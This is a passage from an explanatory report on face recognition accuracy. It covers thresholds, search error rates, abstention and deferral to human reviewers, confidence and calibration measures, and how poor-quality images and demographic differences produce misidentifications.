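# Confidence signals and abstention in automated face recognition

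## What does a face recognition system decide, and what does it mean for it to abstain?

Face recognition software compares images of faces to establish or confirm who someone is. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passport photographs, and police use it to try to identify people in security camera images. The best systems now make very few mistakes on good photographs, but they make more on blurred, small or dark ones. In a police search, a mistake can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

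If a measurable signal could flag the cases a face recognition system is likely to get wrong, an operator could send those cases to a person and let the system decide the rest. Engineers have tried using the match score, estimates of image quality, the spread of probability over possible identities, and agreement between separately trained models. Testing whether any of these signals works first requires knowing what the system decides, how that decision can be wrong, and what it means for a signal to work.

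### From a photograph to a score

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) splits the process into detection, feature extraction and comparison. (Patrick Grother is a researcher at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, the US agency that runs public tests of these systems.) Software first locates a face and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Training adjusts the network so that embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. An embedding carries information only through its position relative to other embeddings, so no single number in it represents a feature such as nose width or eye colour.

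Comparing two faces is then a matter of geometry. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A matcher consists of a network and a way of comparing the embeddings it produces. The comparison gives a similarity score, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The operator picks a threshold, and the system treats any score at or above it as a match.

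Commercial products often put the score on a scale of their own. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) mentions scales that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000, and cautions against reading a similarity score as the probability of a match. A score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores that the same matcher gives to pairs of different people. In an example from his talk, Grother ran photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through a 2025 matcher, which gave 0.4118, and a 2014 matcher, which gave 0.562. The lower score indicated the stronger match, because fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people score that high with the 2025 matcher, while about one in 500 do with the 2014 matcher.

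### One comparison or millions

In verification, also called one-to-one comparison, a person claims an identity and the system checks the claim against one stored image, as when someone unlocks a phone. The false match rate is how often the system accepts the wrong person, and the false non-match rate is how often it rejects the right one.

A search, or one-to-many identification, starts without a claim. The system has a gallery, which is a database of enrolled people, and a probe, which is the image of the person to be identified. It compares the probe with everybody in the gallery and looks at the best score. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, write the standard rule as

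$$s(x) = \max_{c}\; \mu_c\cdot z(x), \qquad \text{name the best match if } s(x)\ge\tau,$$

where $z(x)$ is the embedding of the probe, $\mu_c$ is the stored embedding of gallery member $c$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. (All embeddings here have length one, so the product is the cosine.) If even the best score falls short of $\tau$, the answer is "not in the gallery".

Search is much the harder task, because a stranger gets a fresh chance to resemble somebody with every entry in the gallery. A rough calculation gives the scale. Take a false match rate of one in a million, which according to Grother is about what Apple claims for Face ID. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that a person outside a gallery of $N$ people matches at least one of them would be

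$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N .$$

At a false match rate of one in a million, a search for someone who is not in the gallery has a 0.1% chance of producing at least one false match if the gallery holds 1,000 people, and a 63% chance if it holds one million. Keeping that chance to 0.3% in a gallery of 12 million would take a false match rate of about one in four billion. These figures are only a guide because they assume that comparisons are independent, and real galleries contain relatives. In searches of 12 million mugshots, some supposed strangers score as high as genuine matches. Grother attributes this to twins and siblings, and to record-keeping errors that list one person under two identities, in which case the match is correct.

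Some searches end without a decision from the system. Grother contrasts "lights out" identification, where the system's output stands as the answer, with investigation, where the threshold is zero and the system returns a ranked list of candidates for a person to review. In his toy example, an investigator sees all eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. Raising the threshold to 3.0 leaves only the top candidate and removes the runner-up, which scored 2.998. NIST considers ranked lists suited to police work after an event, and thresholds suited to jobs such as aircraft boarding, where false matches must be rare and staff seldom step in.

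A search with a zero threshold has no output that means "not in the gallery". If the person in the photo was never enrolled, the search still returns a full list, with the most similar enrolled person at the top. Deciding whether anyone on the list is a match is left entirely to the person reading it.

### Three errors and two rates

Researchers call a probe enrolled if its subject is in the gallery and unenrolled if not; many papers use "mated" and "non-mated" instead. When the probe is unenrolled, a search that uses a threshold can err only by naming someone, which is a false acceptance. When the probe is enrolled, the search can err by naming the wrong gallery member, which is a misidentification, or by declaring that the person is not in the gallery, which is a false rejection.

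These errors affect different people. After a false rejection, investigators miss a lead, and as NIST observes, the person in the photograph benefits, whether or not they were involved in the crime. A false acceptance or a misidentification leads investigators to someone who is not in the photograph.

Testers summarise performance with two rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of unenrolled probes for which the search returns any candidate at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of enrolled probes for which the search does not return the true match at or above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers FPIR and raises FNIR. NIST notes that operators usually choose the threshold to hit a target FPIR, sometimes for security and sometimes to limit how many candidates reach human reviewers.

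Neither rate isolates misidentification. FPIR excludes it because FPIR counts only unenrolled probes. FNIR includes it when the true match scores below the threshold. If the wrong person ranks first and the right person second, both above the threshold, a system that reports its top candidate names the wrong person, but FNIR counts the search as a success because the true match was returned.

The chance that a given match is wrong depends partly on how many of the people searched are enrolled, so it is not the same as FPIR, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a system runs 10,000 searches with a fixed matcher and threshold, an FPIR of 0.3% and an FNIR of 0.2%. If half the searches are for enrolled people, the system returns about 15 false matches and 4,990 true ones. If only 100 are, it returns about 30 false matches and 100 true ones, so nearly a quarter of its matches are wrong.

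A fixed threshold also produces different false positive identification rates (FPIR) for different groups. In one of NIST's illustrations, the FPIR for East Asian women is about 200 times that for European women. The gallery in that test held 94,115 women from East Asia and 27,994 from Eastern Europe, so unequal numbers might explain a factor of three or four. Most of the gap must come from how poorly the algorithm distinguishes people within one of the groups. A system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the picture, so a score that is reliable evidence for one group can be weak evidence for another.

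Current accuracy is impressive. NIST released its latest one-to-many results on 4 September 2026, with each algorithm's threshold set for an FPIR of 0.003, or three false alarms per thousand searches for people who are not enrolled. According to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, the third-placed algorithm in searches of mugshots against mugshots missed about 0.1% of enrolled people, and the ninth-placed missed 0.2%. Miss rates were higher for other kinds of image. The fifth-placed algorithm in searches with webcam pictures missed 0.7%, and the tenth-placed in searches between border-crossing photographs missed 1.9%.

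Miss rates also rise with gallery size, and by more than the leading algorithms' results suggest. Among algorithms with results at every size, Biometric Update reports a median miss rate of 0.61% for 640,000 identities, 2.58% for six million and 10.34% for 12 million. Even one of the strongest entries, from the Chinese company SenseTime, went from about 0.06% to 1.95% over the same range. Larger galleries need higher thresholds to keep false alarms at three per thousand, so more genuine matches fall below the threshold.

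In Grother's summary of the state of the art, a search succeeds if the algorithm is recent, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Photographs from a crime scene often have more serious quality problems, and sometimes the person they show is not in the database.

### The option of not answering

NIST (2019) found that in at least 5% of images, the search often put the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. Matchers have improved a good deal since, so the percentage is out of date, but such cases still occur. In a 2026 test, Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people. For at least one of the difficult pictures that remained, the search still ranked him first but with only a weak score.

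When some strangers score as high as a correct match, no threshold separates them. A threshold above that score rejects the correct match, while one below it also accepts the strangers. A system that must always answer will therefore make errors in such cases. If it can abstain, meaning that it gives no automatic decision, ambiguous cases can be handled another way. Abstaining and passing the case to a person is called deferring.

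Abstaining differs from answering "not in the gallery", though the literature confusingly uses "reject" for both. "Not in the gallery" is a decision, and it is wrong whenever the probe is enrolled. A system that abstains makes no claim about the person either way, so it can abstain when it is unsure of a match or unsure that the person is missing from the gallery. In the method of Erlygin and colleagues, the matcher first names someone or declares the probe unknown. A separate score then ranks these decisions by how far to trust them, without changing them.

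The simplest way to let a system abstain is to set two thresholds on the match score. The system names its best match above the upper threshold, declares the person absent from the database below the lower one, and abstains in between. This works to the extent that wrong answers would fall between the thresholds. If a stranger scores well above the upper threshold, the system still gives them someone else's name, which is why people look for signals beyond the score.

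Statisticians call the general scheme selective prediction. Its two basic quantities are coverage, the share of cases the system decides by itself, and the error rate within that share. A system that defers 150 of 1,000 searches has a coverage of 85%, and its error rate is the share of the other 850 that it gets wrong. Any system can avoid errors entirely by deferring every case, which brings its coverage to zero. An investigative search that returns a ranked list already has zero coverage, at least on paper, because a person is supposed to judge every result.

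How much should a system defer? Classical decision theory has an answer, known as Chow's rule, which Erlygin and colleagues take as their starting point: abstain when the expected cost of the best available answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If $p$ is the probability that the chosen answer is wrong, the system should defer when

$$p\times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{review}}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}} .$$

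If an error is 50 times as bad as having a person review the case, the system should defer when the probability of error is above 1/50, or 2%. A case with a 1% chance of error has an expected loss equivalent to 0.5 reviews, so it is better to let the answer stand. At 3%, the expected loss is 1.5 reviews, and a person should look. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a review, the cut-off drops to 0.1%. The harm of a wrongful accusation can't be calculated from financial accounts, so the ratio is a policy choice, and anyone who runs a system without human review makes that choice implicitly.

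This simple form assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers err with probability $h$ on the cases they receive, deferring costs $C_{\text{review}} + h\,C_{\text{error}}$, and the cut-off becomes

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}} + h .$$

With the 50-to-1 ratio and reviewers who are wrong 1% of the time, the system should defer when its probability of error, $p$, is above 3% rather than 2%. If reviewers do no better than the machine on these cases ($h \ge p$), deferring is not worthwhile, however doubtful the machine's answer is. The value of $h$ should be the reviewers' error rate on deferred cases, not their average on ordinary photographs, because deferred cases are likely to be hard for people as well.

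The harm from an error also depends on which answer the system gives. Suppose that naming the wrong person is as bad as 50 reviews and overlooking an enrolled person is as bad as 10. If the system is about to name a man with a 3% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 reviews. That is more than the one review needed if it defers, so it should defer. If it is about to answer "not in the gallery" with the same chance of being wrong, the expected loss is only 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 reviews, and the answer can stand. A confidence signal that doesn't take the pending answer into account treats these two cases the same.

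### How to test a signal

Chow's rule needs the probability $p$, but most signals are not probabilities. An image quality score of 40, for example, gives no cut-off by itself. One can still test whether a signal picks out the cases most likely to be wrong, so that they are reviewed first. The test sorts cases with known answers by the signal, discards more and more of them starting with the most doubtful, and computes the error on the rest at each step. Plotting the remaining error against the share discarded (one minus coverage) gives an error-versus-discard curve. If the signal is good, the curve falls steeply at the start.

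Xie, Byrne and Zisserman ran such a test for verification in *Inducing Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Face Recognition* (2020). They trained a small network to predict, from one face image, how recognisable the face is, and scored each pair of images by the lower of its two predictions. The test set was IJB-C, a collection of unposed photographs and video frames of 3,531 people, which yields about 7 million pairs of the same person and 39 million pairs of different people. One of their matchers, set to a false match rate of one in 100,000, missed 56.7% of the genuine pairs. It missed 35.9% after the 10% of pairs with the lowest predictions were discarded, and 23.1% after 40% were discarded, so discarding the first 10% reduced the miss rate more than discarding the next 30%. Current matchers are far stronger, so this pattern of diminishing returns is more useful today than the specific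 error rates.

The curve depends only on the order of the cases, as Xie and colleagues point out. Doubling every value of the signal, or taking its logarithm, leaves the curve unchanged, so it is fair to compare signals on different scales, such as a quality score and an entropy.

To compare many curves, researchers reduce each to a single number, the Prediction Rejection Ratio (PRR):

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{signal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

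AUC is the area under the curve. "Random" means discarding cases in random order, and "perfect" means discarding all the errors before any correct case. A perfect signal gets 1 and a useless one gets 0.

Suppose a system decides ten cases and gets two wrong. Signal A places the two errors first and fourth in the queue. Signal B places them first and last, so one error is the case ranked least doubtful. The table shows the percentage of errors among the cases that remain after discarding zero to nine cases. The average of each row approximates the area under the curve.

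| Cases discarded | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 20 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Signal A | 20 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.8 | 0.84 |
| Random order | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Signal B | 20 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 20 | 25 | 33.3 | 50 | 100 | 30.3 | −0.61 |

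For Signal A, PRR is (5.8 − 20) / (3.1 − 20) = 0.84. Signal B does worse than chance even though it ranked one of the two errors correctly, because the other error stays in the pool until the end and makes up a growing share of what is left. PRR therefore penalizes confident mistakes severely, which is arguably desirable in this application. It can also fall below −1. If both errors had come last, it would have been −1.69.

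Erlygin and colleagues report PRR values for face searches on IJB-C. They compute the areas from the F1 score, which combines how many matches are right with how many enrolled people the system finds, so their values can't be compared directly with those in the table, though 1 and 0 mean the same. With the threshold set for an FPIR of 5%, plain distance from the threshold reaches 0.73 and their own, much more elaborate score reaches 0.76. At an FPIR of 20%, the values are 0.66 and 0.91. The large improvement therefore comes at a setting where the system wrongly matches one stranger in five to an enrolled person. NIST's setting of 0.3% is well over ten times stricter than the 5% setting, and the advantage shrinks as the setting gets stricter.

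A good PRR on one dataset may not carry over to another. Erlygin and colleagues also combined four simple signals, with weights tuned on separate validation data. The combination had a PRR of 0.70 on IJB-C at an FPIR of 5%, but the same method had a PRR of −2.89 on IJB-B, an earlier and smaller benchmark in the same family.

### Ranking and calibration

A high PRR shows that the errors come early in the queue, but not where to stop deferring. Choosing that point with Chow's rule requires calibrated probabilities. A signal is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, about 2% of the cases given a 2% chance of error turn out to be errors. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups cases by stated probability, takes the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the actual share of errors, and averages the gaps, weighted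 by group size.

The ten cases show that a signal can have one property without the other. A signal that gives the two wrong answers error probabilities of 1.5% and 1.2%, and the eight right answers 0.5% each, ranks the cases perfectly and has a PRR of 1. But it is badly calibrated, because its stated probabilities average under 1% while the true error rate is 20%. A signal that gives every case 20% is perfectly calibrated but has a PRR of 0, because it doesn't distinguish between cases.

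This example applies Chow's rule with the 2% cut-off and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. The signal with the perfect ranking never reaches 2%, so the system defers nothing and both errors go through, for a loss equivalent to 2 × 50 = 100 reviews. The uninformative signal always exceeds 2%, so the system defers all ten cases, for a loss of 10 reviews. Ideally, the system would defer only the two errors, for a loss of 2 reviews. In this example, overconfidence does more damage than having no information, and PRR does not measure this difference.

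Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. With enough cases whose true answers are known, one can fit a curve that converts the signal into an error probability. If the curve always rises, it preserves the order of the cases and therefore the PRR. Erlygin and colleagues fit such a curve to their own score. The repair works only while new cases resemble the ones used for fitting. If the curve was fitted on passport photographs and the probes come from a car park at night, the converted probabilities may be badly off again. This kind of rescaling cannot fix a bad ranking, because it cannot make an error rank as more doubtful than a correct case if the original signal ranked them the other way.

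Still, the two properties are not entirely independent, and an experiment in the same paper suggests why. For each search, Erlygin and colleagues estimate the probabilities of false acceptance, misidentification and false rejection, counting only the errors that the pending decision could produce. The sum of these estimates, with equal weights, is the estimated probability that the decision is wrong, which is the quantity Chow's rule uses when all errors are equally serious. If the estimates were accurate, this sum should rank errors very well, but on IJB-C at an FPIR of 10% it reached a PRR of only 0.44. Tuning the three weights on validation data raised the PRR to 0.84.

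The authors attribute the gap to a large number of small false-rejection risks that dominate the equal-weight sum. Part of the gap may come from the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly turning strangers away and so does not weigh all decisions equally. The same gap would also appear if the estimates were off by different amounts for different decisions, for example too high when the system answers "not in the gallery" and too low when it gives a name. Each kind of case could then be ordered correctly on its own, but the queue would be in the wrong order once the two were mixed.

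## How do poor images lead to confident errors?

Grother describes face recognition as working within a "capture envelope", a set of limits on pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, occlusion and compression. Grother allows the head to turn or nod by only about five degrees and tilt by only about eight. Security camera pictures often fall outside the envelope, and nothing in the basic design of a matcher stops the search when they do. The matcher still produces an embedding, the search finds the nearest gallery member, and the operator gets a score in the usual format.

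### What a poor image does to an embedding

A matcher depends on differences between pixels, and most image defects remove some of those differences. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) degraded synthetic faces to imitate the pictures police publish in appeals for help, and they give the arithmetic for each defect. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the edge of an eyelid fades into the skin around it. Lowering the resolution averages a block of pixels into one, and enlarging the picture does not restore the detail. Overexposure pushes bright areas towards the largest value a pixel can hold, 255. If software adds 100 to pixels of 180 and 220, both become 255 and the difference between them is lost. Low contrast squeezes the values together until neighbouring shades round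 to the same number.

Occlusion and compression also add features that aren't part of the face. Sunglasses replace the eyes with a dark shape that other wearers share. Compression saves space by storing fine patterns coarsely, which smooths skin texture and can create edges that were never on the face. Surveillance pictures tend to have several defects at once. Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* that a surveillance probe may be only 16 to 32 pixels across, with leftover blur, sensor noise and compression.

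The network has no output that means "this face is unreadable". *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) tested three matchers that each take a 112 × 112 pixel image and return 512 numbers, whatever the image shows. Software first enlarges a face that is only 28 pixels wide, so the network processes 12,544 pixels that carry no more information than the original 784.

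The next step hides a possible warning. Most matchers rescale the network's raw output $v$ to length one:

$$z = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Rescaling to length 1 turns the raw vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into the same embedding, (0.6, 0.8). *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) mentions that researchers had already observed that poor images produce raw vectors closer to zero. Rescaling removes this sign of poor quality by giving the embedding of a smudge the same length as that of a passport photograph.

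Any embedding has a nearest gallery member. If embeddings pointed in all directions equally often, a random vector of 512 numbers would have a highest cosine similarity of about 0.16 with anyone in a gallery of 3,000 people, and about 0.23 in a gallery of 12 million. Real strangers score higher because people look alike. In a talk, King (2023), a biometrics researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, searched MORPH, a large research collection of mugshots, with a picture of his own face. He is not in MORPH, but the search returned ten candidates, with scores from 0.374 down to 0.329.

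### Unreadable faces resemble one another

Deng and colleagues found that the embeddings of badly degraded face images gather in one place, rather than scattering towards those of whichever other people are nearby. They first took pictures of eight celebrities and made them steadily worse with blur, occlusion and other defects. As the faces became unreadable, their embeddings left the eight separate clusters and moved into a common one.

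A larger test gave the same result. Deng and colleagues took 10,000 faces from a training collection, corrupted 1,000 of them in various ways, and grouped all the embeddings by distance. One group, made up of unreadable faces, was more than a hundred times the size of any other. The same thing happened with naturally poor faces from WIDERFace, a collection meant for training face detectors. Dark, blurred and half-covered faces all landed in one group, though they look nothing alike to people. Ordinary photographs of objects form separate groups, with blurred pictures in one and dark ones in another. Deng and colleagues conjecture that poor faces group together because telling faces apart depends on fine distinctions, but they did not establish the cause. They saw something similar in software that recognises people by their whole bodies and in software that matches clothes.

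The distances matter most for the errors. Unreadable images of different people were about as close together as good photographs of one person, and about as far from readable faces as strangers are from each other. A simplified model shows what follows. Let $u$ be the direction of a person's embedding in a clear photograph and $w$ the direction of the unreadable cluster, at right angles to $u$. A poor image of that person then has the embedding

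$$z = a\,u + b\,w, \qquad a^2+b^2=1 ,$$

where $a$ shrinks and $b$ grows as the image gets worse. Its cosine with the clear photograph is $a$. Its cosine with an equally poor image of an unrelated person is $b^2$, since $w$ is all the two have in common. At $a=0.6$ and $b=0.8$, the picture scores 0.60 against its owner's mugshot and 0.64 against a stranger's equally bad snapshot. A system with a threshold of 0.62 would make both errors, rejecting the right person and accepting the wrong one.

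The model is crude, but one of the paper's experiments supports it. Deng and colleagues subtracted the component along $w$ from every embedding and compared sets of images from IJB-C again. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the share of genuine pairs that the matcher missed fell from 11.4% to 6.4%, so the component had mostly hindered matching.

They also let the system return "unsure" when either image in a pair was too close to the cluster, and counted every "unsure" as "different people". In single-image comparisons at the same false match rate, misses fell from 45.4% to 18.9%. The system probably found more matches because rejecting unreadable pairs separately allowed a lower threshold. When pairs of unreadable images of different people score high, the operator otherwise has to set the threshold very high to keep them out, and many genuine pairs fall below it.

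The cluster appeared in every matcher tested, despite differences in training data and network size, and it contained largely the same images each time. But those matchers date from the early 2020s, and later work suggests that newer ones can read images that older ones could not, so whether an image is unreadable depends on the matcher as well as the image. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), by Bhatta, Dhakal, King and Bowyer, tests a classifier that judges whether a probe is enrolled from how the other photographs of the top-ranked person rank in the same search. With mugshot-quality probes, it worked well for every matcher tested. With low-resolution probes, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level, when the embeddings came from FaceNet, an older matcher, but stayed high with recent matchers.

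### Poor probes against good galleries

Police usually compare a poor probe with good gallery pictures, such as mugshots. Bhatta and colleagues studied this case with about 127,000 MORPH images of some 26,000 people. The most recent picture of each person served as the probe and the older ones as the gallery. They degraded only the probes, either by blurring them at five levels or by shrinking them in steps from 224 × 224 pixels to 28 × 28. For each search they recorded the best score for the right person and the best score for anyone else.

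As blur increased or resolution decreased, the right person's score fell, while the highest score for a wrong person hardly changed. This fits the geometry, since degrading a probe moves it away from its owner without moving it towards any particular clear face. Eventually the right person's score drops below the highest score for a wrong person, so a wrong person ranks first.

At the strongest blur, this happened in more than 1% of searches for women, and at 28 × 28 pixels in more than 10%. These percentages are for the ArcFace matcher, but Bhatta and colleagues report the same pattern for MagFace and AdaFace, which were designed to take image quality into account during training. They call the percentages false positive identification rates (FPIR). However, the right person was in the gallery in these searches, so the errors are misidentifications and the figures are not comparable with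 the FPIR in NIST's tests.

The galleries held thousands of people rather than millions, which keeps the error rate down. But the experimenters supplied faces that they had already located and aligned, which could raise it. In practice, face detection software may discard a face of 28 pixels before any search begins, unless an operator marks it by hand.

### Why a strict threshold mostly produces misses

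If poor probe images lower the right person's score but leave strangers' scores unchanged, a system with a strict fixed threshold should miss more people without matching more probes to strangers. Cuellar and colleagues found roughly this. They generated 50,000 synthetic faces and drew a gallery of 167, with a racial mix close to that of the US population. They then searched it with 167 probes, 83 of people in the gallery and 84 of people outside it, and repeated the process 256 times. They used the ArcFace matcher at the threshold its software's developers recommend.

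Misses rose as the images got worse, most sharply with blur and low resolution. False positives peaked near the original, undegraded quality, and even the highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. The authors suggest that degradation acts as a filter, because it weakens chance resemblances between strangers along with the real resemblance between two pictures of one person. There was an exception for bad lighting: very low contrast or very high brightness could produce many false positives. (One sentence in the paper's discussion has both error rates rising with degradation. The abstract and the results section contradict it for false positives.)

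The setting is artificial, because a gallery of 167 is tiny and the probes of enrolled people seem to be edited copies of their gallery pictures, which makes them easier to match than a second photograph taken years later. Still, Cuellar and colleagues conclude from the peak that false positives are most likely when the picture looks ideal, which is also when investigators are least likely to question the result.

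Poor images can lead to wrong names when a blurred probe returns nothing and the operator lowers the threshold. The lower threshold also lets through strangers, people who aren't enrolled in the gallery. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, found that for probes of 14 × 14 pixels, a threshold set on clear images rejected more than 98% of enrolled people, while one re-tuned for such probes let through roughly a third of strangers.

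In investigative searches with no threshold, the misidentifications that Bhatta and colleagues counted appear at the top of the candidate list. Police run such searches even with images they know to be bad. Techdirt's *Las Vegas Police Are Running Lots Of Low Quality Images* (2020) reports that the city's police made 924 face searches in 2019, 451 of them with probes the department had classed as "non-suitable". Some of those searches still returned candidates marked as likely positives. The figures are old, and both matchers and police rules may have changed since, but a better matcher would not have stopped the police from running these searches.

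A wrong name can also score high when both the probe and a gallery picture are poor. The $b^2$ term represents this case in the simplified model. A strict threshold gives little protection against it, because the shared defect raises the score. Mugshot galleries should contain few such pictures, but galleries built from the web may contain more. Cuellar and colleagues mention police access to more than 50 billion images, many of them scraped from public websites. Deng and colleagues assume in their search experiments that the gallery is mostly readable. If it is not, they suggest also rejecting any gallery picture that lies too close to the unreadable cluster.

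Direct evidence on this case is limited. Luevano and colleagues treat matching two low-resolution images as a harder bound on the usual task of matching a low-resolution probe to a good image. Pangelinan, King and Bowyer studied identification with poor images on both sides in *When Probe and Gallery are Low Quality*, a paper at WACV's *5th Workshop on Image/Video/Audio Quality Assessment in Computer Vision* (2026). According to its subtitle, accuracy decreases and demographic disparities increase. Pangelinan and colleagues cite it and two earlier studies for the statement that systems with near-perfect accuracy on good images have an FPIR "upwards of 20%" when the probe, the gallery or both are poor. That figure covers three studies with different designs, and at least one of them, by Bhatta and colleagues, uses "FPIR" for misidentifications. It shows that poor images can greatly increase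 errors, but not how often a shared defect is the cause.

People can introduce errors by trying to repair a poor image. Cuellar and colleagues cite a documented case of a police officer who copied facial features from sharp photographs of other faces and pasted them onto a poor picture of a suspect before searching. The edited image may well get a high score because it has plenty of detail, but some of that detail comes from other people's faces.

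### Who bears the errors

The effects of degradation differ between groups, partly because the groups start from different positions. Bhatta and colleagues measured how far apart the two scores in a search are, using

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}}|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{right}}^2+\sigma_{\text{wrong}}^2)/2}} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the spread of the right person's scores and of the best wrong person's scores. To make the comparison fair, they gave each group a gallery of 2,797 people with one picture each. With ArcFace and clear probes, $d'$ was 9.55 for African-American men, 8.43 for white men, 6.84 for white women and 6.82 for African-American women.

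The authors also compared the tails of the score distributions, because errors occur there and averages can hide them. They compared the score that only one in a thousand true matches fell below with the score that only one in a thousand top-scoring strangers exceeded. For African-American men, the first was 0.060 higher than the second. For African-American women, it was 0.044 lower, so the two sets of scores overlapped even before any blurring. Blur lowers true-match scores, so women's searches fail sooner as it increases. Under heavy degradation, the gap between women and men was much larger than the gap between African-American and white people.

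Cuellar and colleagues found a different pattern, with higher error rates for women and for Black people, and the highest for Black women. The gap in false positives was widest on good images and shrank as the images got worse, while the gap in misses grew. With a fixed threshold, Black women therefore run a higher risk of being falsely matched in clear pictures if they are not in the gallery, and of being missed in poor pictures if they are. Software assigned the race and gender labels in this experiment, and only about 5% of the usable synthetic faces were of Black people, so the estimates for that group are based on a less varied set of faces.

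The studies' findings differ more on race than on sex. African-American men had the widest separation of any group in MORPH, while Luevano and colleagues found the African group in their test set the hardest to recognise at every resolution. The studies used different data and tasks, and a result for rank-one search may not hold for a system that uses a fixed threshold. Luevano and colleagues also tried training on low-resolution faces. This improved average accuracy but did not consistently shrink the gap between groups.

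### Four meanings of "confident"

People who complain that a face recognition system was confidently wrong may mean any of four things, and a signal that detects one can miss the others.

A "confident error" most naturally means an error with a high score. When images are poor, such errors come mainly from a defect that the probe and gallery picture share, or from editing. A blurred probe seldom scores high against a clear mugshot, so a falsely high score there is more likely to come from a real lookalike or a relative than from the blur.

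A top rank is much weaker evidence than a high score, though a candidate list makes it look like a finding. In King's search, the top candidate scored 0.374 and the second scored 0.372, while the system's guidance treated scores above 0.7 as a likely match. An investigator who read the scores would dismiss the whole list, but one who saw only the order of the photographs would have no reason to.

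A high normalised probability can be wrong even when the score is low. Many methods turn the scores $s_1,\dots,s_N$ into shares that add up to one:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{\kappa s_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\kappa s_j}} ,$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the formula favours the leader. Suppose that the best candidate in a gallery of 1,000 scores 0.32, everyone else scores 0.15, and $\kappa$ is 64. The best candidate's share is 98%. It would also be 98% if every score were 0.40 higher, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. The shares add up to one over the people in the gallery, with nothing set aside for the possibility that the person is not among them, so 98% here means only that this candidate is well ahead of the rest.

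The fourth meaning is a firm rejection of someone who is enrolled. Suppose the threshold is 0.495 and a badly blurred picture of an enrolled man scores 0.30 against his own mugshot, so the system reports that he is not in the gallery. If the system measures confidence by distance from the threshold, it gives this rejection the same confidence as a match at 0.69, and that confidence rises as the picture gets worse. A low score can come from a clear picture of someone outside the gallery or an unreadable picture of someone in it, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

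## Can a similarity score be turned into a confidence?

The distance between a score and the threshold, $|s-\tau|$, is trivial to compute, and most people would try it first as a measure of confidence. Huber, Terhörst and colleagues (2022), in *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition*, call it "intuitive confidence". They warn that it may work badly when the operator sets the threshold to allow very few false matches.

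A hypothetical matcher shows why. Suppose that with clear images, its scores for different people follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07, and its scores for the same person follow one with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A false match rate of one in a million then requires a threshold of 0.333, but a score of about 0.20 is equally common in both kinds of pair. If the system sees equal numbers of both kinds, a rejection at 0.20 is about as likely to be right as wrong, while a rejection at 0.32 is almost certainly wrong. It is therefore much clearer at 0.32 than at 0.20 whether the two images show the same person, yet distance from the threshold suggests the opposite, because it is only 0.01 at 0.32 and 0.13 at 0.20. A stricter threshold would be even further from 0.20, where the uncertainty is greatest.

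### Adding the uncertainty of the images

Huber and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty of a score, or how much it might have varied, from confidence in a decision, or the belief that the decision is correct. To estimate uncertainty, they run each image through the matcher 100 times, switching off a different random part of the network each time (dropout). The uncertainty of each dimension of the embedding is its standard deviation across the runs.

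For embeddings $x$ and $y$ of length one, the score is the sum of the products $x_i y_i$, so a small change in $x_i$ changes the score by $y_i$ times as much. Combining these effects gives

$$\Delta_s=\sqrt{\sum_i \left(y_i^2\,\Delta_{x_i}^2+x_i^2\,\Delta_{y_i}^2\right)} .$$

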